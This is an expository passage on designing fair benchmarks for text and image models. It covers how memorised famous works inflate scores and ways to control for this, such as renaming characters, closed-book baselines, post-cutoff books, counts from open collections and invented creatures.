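Replacing names is useful only if the task stays as easy for someone who does not know the work. Jiang and Ferraro checked this with three volunteers, two of whom had never seen the series. The volunteers answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the original names and then again with the new ones, and marked none as unsolvable after the change. In a second check, they saw the correct answers alongside the renamed passages and found no answer that the new names had made wrong or ambiguous.

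According to the main text, no volunteer's accuracy changed by more than 2.2 points, but an appendix lists changes of +0.9, −2.7 and −7.2 points. The volunteer who knew the series had the largest drop, which is consistent with familiarity helping people too, but one person is not enough to establish that. The volunteers had also already seen every question when they took the renamed version, so practice could have hidden some of the harm from renaming. All the questions were multiple choice, so the check provides no evidence about summaries.

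Renaming characters can lower a summary's score, because the score depends on how many words and phrases the summary shares with a reference summary written by people. If the reference still has "Phoebe" and the model writes "Yunsheng", the overlap falls even when the model's summary is just as good. Peng and Chen avoided this by putting the original names back before scoring.

The replacement lists contain some odd choices. According to the main text, the Chinese names match the characters' genders, but the list for *Friends* is the same one that an appendix labels "with gender swap". Monica becomes Bojing, and GPT-4 calls Bojing "he" in a character description it wrote from the renamed dialogue. For *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the list replaces "The Count" with Nüxia, which means a female warrior, and "Monte Cristo" with Mingxia, so one man gets two unrelated names. These choices could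 easily confuse a model even if it had not relied on memory when reading the original text.

Other features of the method would make the drops too small. Jiang and Ferraro renamed only the main characters, and they note that a script can contain dozens of times as many minor names. The name Koothrappali might be enough to identify *The Big Bang Theory*. The catchphrases and plots also stay the same.

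A replacement name from the same culture disturbs the text least but leaves a famous work easier to recognise, while one from a distant culture hides the work better but may change how a model processes the passage. Replacing every name consistently, preserving genders and family relations, and running the same procedure on an obscure work would show how much of a drop in score comes from the replacement itself.

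Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may cope better with odd names, but they may also be better at recognising a famous story from its details, so the drops could be smaller or larger today.

### Guessing a missing name

Jiang and Ferraro modelled their approach partly on an earlier test, the name cloze, which Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Speak, Memory*. The test uses passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contain one character's name and no other names of people or places. The researchers remove the name and ask the model to supply it. In a passage from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, for instance, the missing name is that of Kate, whom the narrator silently curses for not giving her a biography of the man she is about to interview.

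Nothing in such a passage reveals the name, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the model has learned the book. One of the researchers took the test using only the passages and got none right. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would give the right answer 0.6% of the time.

Chang and colleagues tested models on 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction. GPT-4 supplied the right name in 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% from the first Harry Potter book and 51% from *The Fellowship of the Ring*. The version of ChatGPT available at the time did so in 82%, 43% and 20%.

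The averages for whole categories were much lower and very uneven:

| Category | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Novels published before 1923 | 24.4% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% |
| Horror | 5.4% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% |
| Romance | 2.9% |
| Pulitzer Prize nominees | 2.6% |
| English-language fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% |

Of the 20 in-copyright books that GPT-4 had memorised best, 12 were science fiction or fantasy, including *Dune*, *The Hunger Games* and *A Game of Thrones*. Benchmarks that use *The Lord of the Rings* or Harry Potter therefore draw on the modern genre that GPT-4 had memorised best by a wide margin. A bestselling romance or thriller would probably have been much less familiar to the model, even if just as many people had read it.

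The amount of a book's text on the web partly explains these differences. Chang and colleagues searched for ten-word strings from each book and compared the number of results with GPT-4's accuracy. The rank correlation between accuracy and the number of Google results was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later books. Strings from the first Harry Potter book averaged 3,074 results, compared with 41 for *A Game of Thrones*. Many of the pages were reviews, quotation collections and study guides rather than copies of the whole book.

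Familiar books also affected GPT-4's answers about other books. When it made mistakes on books that were among neither the best nor the worst memorised, its wrong answers were names associated with well-memorised books several times as often as names associated with poorly memorised ones. A model writing about an obscure character might similarly borrow details from a famous one. The gap between famous and obscure subjects would then come partly from borrowed details lowering the obscure subject's score, and partly from the model knowing more about the famous subject.

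### Which tasks benefit from knowing the book

The name cloze measures what a model has learned, but a benchmark author also needs to know whether that knowledge improves other scores. Chang and colleagues tested this with two further tasks, comparing the 10% of books on which GPT-4 scored highest in the name cloze with the 10% on which it scored lowest.

In one task, the model read a 250-word passage and estimated the year the book first appeared. GPT-4's average error was 0.6 years for the well-memorised books and 14.5 years for the others. ChatGPT's average errors were 3.3 and 29.8 years, and it declined to answer for 4% and 9% of the books, respectively.

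Scholars estimate a text's date from its vocabulary, spelling and the objects it mentions, but these clues are very unlikely to give the right year almost every time. GPT-4 more likely recognised the book and recalled its publication date. Anyone who had tested it only on *Pride and Prejudice* and similar classics would have greatly overestimated its ability to date an unknown manuscript.

In the other task, GPT-4 estimated how much time passes within a passage, from seconds to years. Facts about a book's publication don't help, because each passage has its own answer. The rank correlation between GPT-4's answers and those of human readers was 0.50 for the well-memorised books and 0.27 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers widened the comparison to the top and bottom fifths, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.46.

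This contrast is some of the best evidence on whether the benefit of familiarity is confined to familiar subjects. The benefit was very large when the answer was a fact about the book and undetectable in the wider comparison when the answer had to come from the passage. The second task was small and noisy, so it could have missed a moderate effect, and neither task required creative writing. Still, the results suggest that a benchmark author should ask how much of a good output consists of facts about the subject. For example, a scene in which Harry Potter visits his old school requires many more of these facts than a scene between two strangers at a bus stop, which requires almost none even if one of them has his name.

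### Finding spells with and without the books

A closed-book baseline is the score a model gets without the source text it is supposed to read. An informal test from February 2026 illustrates why this baseline matters. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (HellsMaddy, 2026), a Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's new model, the user ck_one reported giving the model the first four Harry Potter books, about 733,000 tokens, and asking it to find every spell. The model listed 49 of 50 officially documented spells.

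The model may have scored 49 out of 50 without reading the very long text well. Other users quickly pointed out that many websites list the spells and that the model had probably also learned the books. Ahmed and colleagues had already recovered almost all of the first book from an earlier Claude model.

A user called angst then asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the spells without giving it the books or web search, and reported that it recalled 42. Another user counted 45 or 46 in the same answer, depending on how paired and repeated spells are treated. When ck_one tried it without the books, the model missed about 15, so it recalled roughly 35.

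These baselines change what the test can show. Let T be the number of items, C the number the model gets right without the text, and O the number it gets right with the text. If every item it recalls without the text also appears in its answer with the text, then the share of the remaining items that it found with the help of the text is

(O − C) / (T − C)

With a baseline of 42, this is (49 − 42) / (50 − 42), or 7 out of 8. With a baseline of 35, it is 14 out of 15. The model did well either way, but only about 7 to 14 of the 49 spells are evidence that it read the books.

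The model may have found all of the other 35 to 42 spells in the text, or it may have recited some or all of them from memory. The baseline does not show which, because the test cannot distinguish reading from recall for spells the model could have listed without the text.

These figures are also rough. The users did not use the same prompt or answer key, and a count of 42 recalled spells may include some that are not on the list of 50. A third user, who supplied no books and turned off web search, received a list of 130 spells. Even the one spell the model missed, Slugulus Eructo, may not be a real error. The books describe its effect, which is to make a person vomit slugs, but apparently never use the name, which comes from a video game. A model working only from the books would have been right to leave it out, whereas one reproducing a fan website might have included it.

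A closed-book score can also understate how much a model remembers. Users in HellsMaddy's thread noted that a model may stop a long list early, and that seeing the text of the books might help it recall facts it would not recall from the question alone. If so, some of the seven to fourteen extra spells could still have come from memory.

Several users suggested replacing the spell names in the books with invented ones. Any real spell the model then listed would have come from memory, while any invented spell must have come from the text. One user objected that strange words might stand out and make the search easier, and another that the model might mix real and invented names. Another suggestion was to add a single extra spell, leaving the rest of the text intact, and see whether the model found it. A test author can also avoid the problem by using recent novels, as Karpinska, Thai and colleagues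 did in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024).

The same check works for generative benchmarks that supply source material. Suppose the task is to read a chapter of *The Hobbit* and write a next scene in keeping with it. The benchmark's developers could run the same task with only the title and the characters' names. If the scores barely differ, the benchmark measures little of what the model learned from reading the chapter.

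### How often models copy when they write stories

Writing a new story gives a model more freedom than identifying a speaker or listing spells, and the available evidence suggests that word-for-word copying is rare. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,272 short stories by human authors from Books3, a large collection of digitised books. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned each story into a writing prompt that kept its main characters, setting and theme. Five language models then wrote their own stories, typically several thousand words long, from each prompt.

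The study was meant to distinguish AI stories from human ones by their narrative choices, such as how often they jump in time or state their own moral. If models had reproduced famous stories from memory, some of the "AI" stories would have been human writing. The researchers therefore compared each generated story with the original behind its prompt and flagged it if the two shared at least one run of 13 words, beyond what they found in randomly paired stories.

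The first check for overlap flagged 352 of 50,672 comparisons (0.70%), with rates ranging from 0.43% for Kimi K2.5 to 1.17% for Gemini 3 Flash. A second check, for longer and nearly verbatim overlap, flagged only 73. The strongest matches were mostly with classics such as *The Yellow Wallpaper*, *Heart of Darkness* and *The Legend of Sleepy Hollow*, which fits the evidence that models are best at reproducing the most widely reprinted works.

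Russell and colleagues then removed every prompt with a flagged story and repeated their main analysis. Their score for distinguishing human from AI stories by narrative features rose from 93.18 to 93.23 out of 100, and their score for identifying which of the six sources had written a story rose from 68.42 to 68.68.

The small amount of overlap is good evidence against one worry about famous subjects, that models usually answer story prompts by reciting memorised stories. Copying evidently had almost no effect on this study's conclusions.

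The stable scores are limited evidence about the effect of famous subjects, because the researchers removed only 1.67% of the prompts. Suppose a detector were right 80% of the time on those prompts and 93.4% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy would be about 93.2%, and removing the flagged prompts would raise it by only 0.2 points. A large difference on a few famous stories can have little effect on an average over thousands of ordinary ones. The same difference would change the average much more in a benchmark where half the prompts concern Harry Potter and Sherlock Holmes.

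The audit also looked only for shared wording. A model that recognised *The Yellow Wallpaper* from its premise could reuse the plot, the narrator's gradual breakdown and the ending in its own words without being flagged. The result might be better than a story the model wrote from an equally detailed but unfamiliar premise. Russell and colleagues did not compare the quality of stories from famous and obscure premises, and neither Peng and Chen nor Jiang and Ferraro had models write original stories. A direct test would give models matched prompts about famous and invented characters, then ask readers who know neither to judge the results.

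## Finding subjects that are rare or too recent to have been learned

An existing character can serve as an unfamiliar subject only if the models under test have learned little about it. Benchmark authors can look for evidence of this in open training data, public signs of the character's fame, or the date the character first appeared. The main danger is choosing a character that only seems unfamiliar. An author who compares Gandalf with another character the models have learned well will find a small gap in scores and may wrongly conclude that familiarity hardly matters.

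### Counting pictures in open collections

The simplest count uses captions:

1. List every name and spelling of the subject.
2. Search the captions of an open collection, such as LAION, for each of them.
3. Look at a sample of the matching pictures, and multiply the number of captions by the share of the sample that shows the subject.
4. Keep the subject only if the result is far below the few hundred images at which a recognisable likeness begins.

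If 5,000 captions name a character and 120 of 200 sampled pictures show him, the estimate is 5,000 × 120/200, or 3,000 images. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) used this method to estimate image counts for people and painters in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, the first version of the threshold study. LAION provides only the pictures' web addresses, many of which no longer work. The researchers could download only 74% of the pictures they looked for, so they had to assume that the missing ones resembled the rest.

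Shortened names can cause the same undercounting as Thandiwe Newton's two spellings. The painter Gustav Adolf Mossa has 19 images under his full name but 15,850 under "Mossa" alone. Some of those may be unrelated to him, which is another reason to look at a sample. A search for "Gandalf" would also miss captions that call him only Mithrandir or the Grey Pilgrim, and Russian and Chinese captions that write his name in other scripts.

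Some pictures also show a subject that their captions don't name. A photograph of someone dressed as Gandalf may have the caption "my costume for Saturday". Verma and colleagues assumed that a subject was present only if the caption mentioned it, which is more reasonable for portraits of politicians than for fictional characters. Udandarao and colleagues measured a related problem by comparing the concepts that a tagging program found in each picture with those in its caption. The picture and caption had no concepts in common in 5% of the pairs in one LAION collection and 36% of those in a collection of Flickr photographs.

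A low count can therefore mean that a subject is rare or that people seldom mention it. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) makes this point about its counts from LAION captions. Words for objects, colours and food were generally more common than words for mental states and moral judgments, but the difference could have come from the pictures themselves or only from what caption writers tend to mention.

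An image-similarity search can find uncaptioned pictures of a subject. A program converts every picture in a collection into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures have similar lists, and then finds the pictures closest to a few reference images of the subject. A search for Gandalf would probably also return pictures of Dumbledore, Saruman and Father Christmas. Verma and colleagues had to replace an early face-recognition program because it was poor at telling people apart in some demographic groups. The method also needs reference images, which don't exist for characters in a novel that nobody has illustrated.

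Pictures of Gandalf whose captions don't name him, like the unnamed pictures of Jingliu, do little to teach a generator his name. But if the captions say "old wizard with a staff", the pictures could help with a prompt that describes Gandalf in those words. Whether to count them therefore depends on whether the prompt names him or describes him.

### Counting mentions in text

For a text generator, the author can count mentions with an index of word sequences. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index of 5 trillion tokens from about 6 billion documents, which can look up a phrase of any length. *Counting Clues* (2025) used this tool to count medical diagnoses in RedPajama, an open collection of about 1.4 trillion tokens, and explains several limits that would also affect a search for characters:

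- **Spelling.** The index stores tokens, and a capital letter or a leading space can change how a word is divided into tokens. "Gandalf" and "gandalf" may therefore have separate counts.
- **Alternative names.** One group of alternatives can contain at most four terms, so a longer list takes several searches. Adding up the results counts some mentions twice if one name contains another, as "Gandalf the Grey" contains "Gandalf".
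- **Combinations.** A search for two terms together covers a stretch of at most 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words. It misses a character whose name and description are further apart, and it includes passages where "Gandalf" and "umbrella" both occur but he isn't holding one.

The imitation thresholds apply only to pictures, so a count of mentions in text needs other points of comparison. An author could look up Gandalf, a few moderately famous characters, and an invented name that should return almost nothing. If the invented name returns thousands of mentions, it is probably a real surname or a common phrase, and the candidate's name could be too.

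### Why an open collection is only a proxy

These counts usually come from a different collection than the model's training data. Udandarao and colleagues found that counts agree fairly well across web collections, but most of their concepts were ordinary things, such as goldfish and hats, and the counts for a single character could easily disagree.

One of their own collections, CC-3M, shows how this can happen. Its makers removed proper nouns from the captions, so a search for Gandalf should find nothing even if he appears in the pictures. In a private collection, the same search could find many matches if the owner had licensed stills from a film studio.

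The age of a collection causes a more predictable error. The LAION collections used to train Stable Diffusion date from 2022 or earlier. Rebecca Yarros's fantasy novel *Fourth Wing* came out in May 2023 and became an international bestseller. Its heroine should be almost absent from those collections, but a generator trained in 2026 may have learned from thousands of pictures of her. A low count is evidence that a subject is rare only if the collection is considerably newer than the subject.

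A subject can also be rare in captions but common in life. The 290 concepts in Udandarao and colleagues' "Let It Wag!" test include cricket bowling and pizza tossing, which millions of people would recognise. Caption writers may describe these scenes in other words, for example by naming the bowler.

### Public signs of obscurity

When no suitable collection exists, an author can use public signs of how well known a subject is. These signs are easy to gather, but each measures something other than training data:

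| Sign | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | Current public interest | Interest changes after the training cutoff and differs between languages |
| Search hits | Pages that contain the words | A title made of common words matches unrelated pages |
| Amount of fan art | Pictures by enthusiasts | Artists may not name the character in the text beside the picture |
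| Study guides | Use in schools | Guides in English neglect books that are famous elsewhere, and most popular fiction |

Fan art is probably the most useful sign that an image generator has learned a subject, because the pictures themselves could be in the training data. For text, search hits for distinctive phrases are a better sign. Chang and colleagues found that the number of hits tracked GPT-4's knowledge of older novels well, but its knowledge of newer ones only moderately. An author who wants an obscure subject should check several signs and reject the subject if any of them suggests it is well known.

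In *Story Ribbons*, Yeh, Menon and colleagues (2025) built a tool that uses a language model, mostly GPT-4o-mini, to divide a story into scenes and extract its characters, themes and quotations. To see whether the model did better on texts it might have memorised, they took 30 works from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They called a work well known if both SparkNotes and LitCharts, two publishers of study guides, covered it, which gave 22 well-known works and 8 lesser-known ones. They also added six novels written by GPT-4o-mini, which were unlikely to have appeared word for word in its training data.

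Performance did not differ significantly between the well-known and lesser-known works. That is weak evidence against an effect of familiarity, because the lesser-known group includes Goethe's *Faust*, *The Art of War* and *Dream of the Red Chamber*, one of the most famous novels in Chinese. All eight works in that group, including less famous ones such as *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall*, are free online, so the model may have trained on their full text. The study guides therefore separated books that American students often read from books they read less often.

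Familiarity could also do little to help with this task, because the model was given the text. The synthetic novels support this explanation, since about 90% of the quotations the model extracted from them were real, compared with 85% for human works other than plays. But the synthetic novels were also shorter and simpler, and the model had written them itself, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory.

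### Choosing works from after the training cutoff

It is often easier to establish when a work became public than how rare it is. A test designer can find the latest training cutoff among the models being compared and choose only works that first became public after it.

The best-known example for novels is NoCha, a benchmark by Karpinska and colleagues. It covers 67 books, of which 63 came out in 2023 or 2024 and four are classics, including *The Great Gatsby*. Readers of the books wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim about the same event. In Stuart Turton's *The Last Murder at the End of the World*, for instance, a teacher called Niema tells her students that a fog kills anything it touches. The true claim is that she is lying, and the false one is that her research supports the warning.

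A model receives the whole book and judges one claim at a time. It earns a point only if it judges both the true and the false claim in a pair correctly, so answering "true" every time scores zero, and random guessing scores about 25%. GPT-4o judged 77.5% of the true claims and 75.9% of the false ones correctly, but got both right in only 55.8% of pairs. Human readers agreed with the answer key on about 97% of claims.

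Karpinska and colleagues also compared scores on books from 2023 and 2024, because some of the 2023 books might have been in the training data and the 2024 ones probably were not. GPT-4o scored 56.7% on the 2023 books and 53.5% on the 2024 ones, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 37.4% and 30.7%. The other four commercial models did slightly better on the newer books. GPT-4o scored 73.3% on *The Great Gatsby*, but that score is based on only 15 pairs. These results are consistent with models having a large advantage on a classic and little or none on a year-old novel, but the claims may also have differed in difficulty.

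The advantage of a recent book is temporary. Yu, Chung and colleagues argue in *PRELUDE* (2025) that newer models inevitably become familiar with NoCha's books as training collections grow. They tested GPT-4o on NoCha's public sample without giving it the books, and it scored 80.2, where guessing would give 50. When it received relevant excerpts, it scored 73.8. But the public sample consists of the four classics, so this result shows that GPT-4o had learned about *The Great Gatsby* and similar books and is no evidence about the recent novels. The argument is still persuasive for models whose training cutoffs fall in 2025 or later.

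A new prompt about an old book does not satisfy the date rule. In Yu and colleagues' own benchmark, models judge whether a newly generated backstory for a character is consistent with the book the character comes from. The characters come from 13 established books, including *The Count of Monte Cristo*. The backstories cannot have been in any model's training data, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.1 without the books and 60.7 with excerpts from them, which suggests that it was relying mostly on what it had already learned.

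For pictures, Son, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *World-to-Image*, created a set of 100 prompts called NICE. It has 20 prompts in each of five categories: memes, news, popular culture, celebrities and niche concepts. Each prompt either refers to something from after 2024 or mixes two distinct concepts. A language model graded how accurately the pictures followed these prompts and those in two general sets, DiffusionDB and Lexica:

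| Generator | NICE | DiffusionDB | Lexica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.3 | 76.9 | 77.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 69.7 | 79.0 | 79.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 79.4 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| OmniGen2 | 75.5 | 81.9 | 83.6 |
| OmniGen2 with search and prompt rewriting | 86.8 | 87.4 | 89.8 |

The four generators without search scored 4 to 10 points lower on NICE than on the general sets. Recent subjects can explain only part of that gap, because some prompts test unusual combinations of subjects that a recent generator could have learned. One shows a version of Doge, a meme from 2013, watching a crash in TikTok's share price, and another puts the streamer Kai Cenat, who was already famous in 2023, in a spaceship. Son and colleagues do not report separate scores for these prompts and those with recent subjects, so we can't tell from NICE how much a subject's date matters.

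### How familiar material gets past a date rule

A work published after a model's training cutoff can still contain much that the model has already learned, most obviously when the work is a sequel. NoCha includes Sarah J. Maas's *House of Flame and Shadow*, which came out in January 2024 but is the third book in a popular series, so its main characters had first appeared years earlier. It also includes Rebecca Ross's *Divine Rivals* and its sequel, *Ruthless Vows*. Retellings have the same problem, because a new version of a fairy tale keeps much of the old plot.

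Works are often publicized before they are released, so the date to compare with a model's training cutoff is the first public mention of the work. Film studios and game companies release trailers and concept art months or years ahead, and publishers reveal covers and send out advance copies. Some of NoCha's readers had such copies. Other readers who receive them post reviews, which can enter the training data before the book does.

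An adaptation can make an old, obscure book familiar, and the book may then lose its value as an unfamiliar subject. An adaptation can also change what a model learns about a book. While checking NoCha's claims, Karpinska and colleagues found that a reader had confused parts of *The Great Gatsby* with a film version. A model trained on film stills and reviews could make the same mistake.

A developer may retrain a model on newer data and keep the same product name, so the author should record the exact version and check the date again whenever a new one joins the comparison. A date rule gives no protection if the model can use live search. OmniGen2 scored 6.4 points lower on NICE than on DiffusionDB, but only 0.6 points lower with search and prompt rewriting. Rewriting probably accounted for some of that change, because a separate method that only rewrote the prompts raised OmniGen2's NICE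 score from 75.5 to 79.0.

Choosing works by date also doesn't control for how popular they will become. Karpinska and colleagues chose books by asking readers which recent ones they had read, which favours bestsellers. Their list includes *Fourth Wing*, which was a good choice for testing a model trained in 2022 but would be a poor one for a model trained in 2026.

### A fantasy novel to set against *The Lord of the Rings*

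A less familiar novel chosen for comparison with *The Lord of the Rings* should also be fantasy, because genre can affect scores on its own. On NoCha, the six commercial models averaged 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 38.8% on speculative fiction, which includes fantasy. Karpinska and colleagues caution that the speculative books were longer and that the claims about them may have been harder. Whatever the cause, a contemporary crime novel might be easier for a model than an equally unfamiliar fantasy novel, in which case the comparison would hide part of the inflation.

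The date rule narrows the choice most. If the comparison includes GPT-Image-2, whose knowledge cutoff is December 2025, every book in NoCha is too old. The tester needs a novel that its publisher first announced in 2026, after the cutoff of every other model in the comparison too. The novel should have no earlier stories set in the same world, and the tester should turn off web search during the test.

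A book with a recent enough publication date is still unsuitable if fan art of its characters already exists, or if the writer first published the story in instalments on a website. Characters whose names are common words are also poor choices, because every later search for them is harder to interpret.

If no new novel is suitable, the author can look for an older one that few people have read, relying mainly on counts of how often it appears in the collection. The novel should be several years older than the collection, so that any pictures and discussion of it have had time to appear there. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce almost none of the text of Terry Goodkind's *Wizard's First Rule*, but the novel would fail this check because stills from the television series are likely to be in the collection. NoCha's list also has fantasy novels that seem much less widely read, such as Kelby C. Hughes's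 *Helpless*, but they date from 2023 and 2024, so only a very recent collection would give a useful count.

A last check is to ask each model to draw a character from the name alone, or to answer questions about the plot without being given the text. A correct result rules the book out, but a wrong result does not prove that the model is unfamiliar with it.

### When the obscure book has elves and dragons

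A novel can pass all these checks and still consist largely of familiar parts. Many fantasy novels use elves, dragons, wizards and ruined towers, which appear in enormous numbers of pictures and stories. Suppose the chosen book has an elf archer called Sereth. A scene with her could be set against one with Legolas, the elf archer in *The Lord of the Rings*:

| Part of the scene | *The Lord of the Rings* | The obscure novel | Has a model probably learned the second version? |
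|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of figure | An elf with a bow | An elf with a bow | Yes |
| Individual | Legolas, with long fair hair | Sereth, with a shaved head and copper earrings | No, though it has learned each feature |
| Opponent | A winged beast | A dragon covered in moss | It has learned dragons, but probably few with moss |
| Setting | A wide river at night | A flooded library | It has learned both parts, but perhaps not together |

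A model's training on elves and bows helps with both prompts, so it largely cancels out when the author compares the scores. The difference mainly reflects what the model learned about Legolas and his surroundings, so this is the right comparison for measuring how much a famous franchise adds to a score. A good picture of Sereth doesn't show that the model can draw any unfamiliar subject equally well, because most of her scene was familiar.

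Familiar parts can also make the obscure scene harder. A generator trained on thousands of pictures of scaly dragons may leave the moss off this one, much as Stable Diffusion tended to replace an unusual action with a more common one. The model would then lose points because dragons are familiar, and the gap between the two novels' scores would overstate how much it gained from knowing Legolas.

It helps to look up the parts of a scene as well as the names. A test's author can count how often "elf", "dragon" and "moss" each appear, then search for "dragon" and "moss" together. A scene that combines common parts in a rare way tests whether a model can put familiar things together. If the kinds of creature must also be unfamiliar, the author will probably have to invent them.

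## Inventing subjects and recombining familiar ones

A newly invented creature has no training pictures, so nobody needs to count them. Its author has to describe it completely, because the model has no other information about it. It is quicker to combine familiar things in ways that nobody has probably drawn or written about. A program can produce millions of such combinations, but their parts remain familiar.

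### Writing a creature from scratch

A useful description lists only what a judge can see. Details such as "ancient", "cunning" and "sacred to the hill people" may improve a story, but a judge can't check them in a picture.

*ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an image benchmark that combines visual features at random, leaves out features that rarely go with anything else, such as a spongy texture. It also leaves out features that generators of the time could not draw even alone, such as the number six, and those that are a matter of opinion, such as a minimalist style. When a prompt mentions size, the benchmark adds a second object for comparison, because nobody can tell whether an object on its own is tiny.

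Here is a creature written along these lines:

> The tollock is a four-legged animal with smooth blue skin, a square head, a single horn under its chin and a long tail that ends in a yellow tuft. It stands on a flat roof and drinks from a bucket. Its back is higher than the top of the brick chimney beside it.

The checklist has one question for each feature:

| Question for the judge | A likely mistake |
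|---|---|
| Does the animal have exactly four legs? | A fifth leg behind the others |
| Is its skin blue? | Grey or brown skin |
| Is its skin smooth? | Short fur, like a cow's |
| Is its head square? | A long, rounded muzzle |
| Does it have exactly one horn? | Two horns, like a bull's |
| Is the horn under its chin? | A horn on the forehead, like a unicorn's |
| Does its tail end in a yellow tuft? | A tuft the same colour as the skin |
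| Is it standing on a flat roof? | A sloping roof |
| Is its back higher than the top of the chimney? | A chimney that towers over it |
| Is it drinking from a bucket? | A bucket standing unused beside it |

Many of these mistakes would turn the tollock into an animal the model already knows.

The same method works for places and costumes. A harbour might have black sand, a single glass crane and boats hanging from ropes. A costume might have one red sleeve, a collar of spoons and mismatched boots.

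Wu and colleagues use such checklists to calculate the average share of features that are right and the share of pictures in which every feature is right. The effect of familiarity can look much larger on the second score. Suppose a model gets each of ten features right 95% of the time for a famous creature and 90% of the time for the tollock, and its mistakes are independent. The first score differs by 5 points. The second is about 60% (0.95¹⁰) for the famous creature and about 35% (0.90¹⁰) for the tollock, a difference of 25 points.

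The kinds of features in a prompt also affect the score. When prompts contained one object and one further feature, the generator DALL-E 3 got every colour and style right, but only 75% of numbers and 61% of positions. An author who compares the tollock with a famous creature should therefore give both about the same number of colours, counts and positions. Automated judging is also less reliable for positions. GPT-4o, the judge for ConceptMix, agreed with the majority of human raters on 91% of questions about objects but 73% of those about positions, so a person should probably check where the horn is.

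An author can also start from an ordinary object and change it. *Echo-4o* (2025) introduces Imagine-Bench, which adds fantastical features to common objects and scores each picture as

score = 0.8 × min(F, I) + 0.2 × A

where F measures whether the picture has the fantastical feature, I whether the object is still recognisable, and A how attractive the picture is. Suppose the prompt asks for a teapot made of cloud, and each part has a maximum of 10. A beautiful but ordinary teapot might get F = 0, I = 10 and A = 10, for a score of only 2. Taking the lower of F and I prevents a model from earning most of the marks with the familiar version. The rule does not suit the tollock, which has no original form to preserve.

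### Descriptions that lead back to a famous face

An invented description can accidentally match someone famous. In *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Fraser (2026) prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 with features such as platinum blonde hair, a beauty mark, red lips and 1950s Hollywood glamour. The prompts did not name Marilyn Monroe, but Fraser counted 9 of the first 111 pictures as close to her.

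Later rounds had success rates of 53% to 70%, but by then Fraser had trained the model further on the pictures that looked most like Monroe, so these rates are poor evidence of what a description does by itself. Even the first rate comes from a deliberate attempt to describe one of the most photographed people of the twentieth century. An accidental match is probably rarer, but easy to check for. Whoever wrote the description can generate a few dozen pictures from it and see whether a known character keeps turning up, as one would for a grey beard, a pointed hat and a staff.

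### Names that mean nothing

The tollock's name adds no information to its description, but it could still change the picture. In 2022 people noticed that image generators consistently turned the nonsense word "crungus" into the same sort of creature. Fraser's second experiment tested whether other invented words have this effect.

Fraser made 350 nonsense strings and added four words, including "crungus", that have established meanings or associations. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated 16 pictures for each, using a prompt of the form "a snudgeoid", for a total of 5,664. For each picture, a program then found the most similar other picture. A word's consistency score is the share of its 16 pictures whose closest match came from the same word. A score of 1 means the word always produced something distinctive.

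| Kind of string | Examples | Number | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known words | mushroom, goblin | 4 | 0.67 |
| Built from suggestive English sounds | snudgeoid, broomix | 200 | 0.37 |
| Random but pronounceable | diwoz, ramum | 100 | 0.21 |
| Random consonants | nkblq, rjrv | 50 | 0.14 |

The suggestive sounds included "cr-", as in crash and crush, and "-oid", as in android. The difference between the second and third rows is statistically significant, but the difference between the last two is not.

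Fraser checked whether the ten nonsense strings with perfect scores referred to anything real, and several did. "Skogum" produced forests, and *skog* is Swedish for forest. "Gopis" are the milkmaids of Hindu tradition, and "coxen" appears in the name of an Australian parrot. Fraser dismissed one string of consonants as a probable technical accident, which left three words. "Snudgeoid" produced robots, "crashax" produced off-road vehicles, and "broomix" produced a cartoon character who looked as if he belonged in an *Asterix* comic.

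Fraser's conclusion that the sounds alone gave these three words their appearance goes beyond the evidence. Fraser rejected "crashor" and "groomus" because they contain "crash" and "groom", but kept "crashax" and "broomix", which contain "crash" and "broom". The model processes a word in pieces, so it may have responded to real words and endings.

Under either explanation, a made-up name can carry visual associations, which could help or hurt depending on whether they fit the description. "Tollock", for example, resembles "bullock" and might lead a model to draw a second horn. Fraser measured the effect in one old model and with the name alone, and a full description should weaken it. Consistency also varied widely within each group, so a test author cannot judge a name by its sound. It is safer to have each model draw "a tollock" 16 times without the description, and to replace the name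 if the pictures have much in common. Leaving the name out avoids the problem, but the prompt then no longer matches a famous one that includes a name.

### Imaginary documents

Tests of text models can use invented facts in place of invented creatures. For *REPLIQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) paid a company to produce 17,954 documents about imaginary people, places and events. The company's 80 to 90 writers covered 17 topics, including local news, folklore and company policies, and used random name generators to avoid naming real people. Each document is about 1,000 words long and has five questions. One document describes a ransomware attack on "Greenfield University" in October 2023.

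The question writers saw only a summary of each document, so the full document does not answer about a fifth of the questions. A model should say that the answer is missing in these cases, so testers can catch models that invent one.

Monteiro and colleagues compared 18 language models on the first part of this collection, RepLiQA, and on TriviaQA, an older test whose documents come from Wikipedia. They measured recall, the share of words in the correct answer that also appeared in the model's answer. The models generally did better on TriviaQA, though a few had similar results on both. Command R+'s recall on RepLiQA's imaginary documents was about half its recall on TriviaQA.

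The two tests may differ in difficulty, so a closed-book baseline, in which models answer without the documents, is better evidence. The models that Monteiro and colleagues checked did about as well on TriviaQA without the documents as with them, and the GPT models did slightly better without them. The same models did badly on RepLiQA without the documents. TriviaQA was therefore mostly measuring what these models had learned in training, while doing well on RepLiQA required reading the documents.

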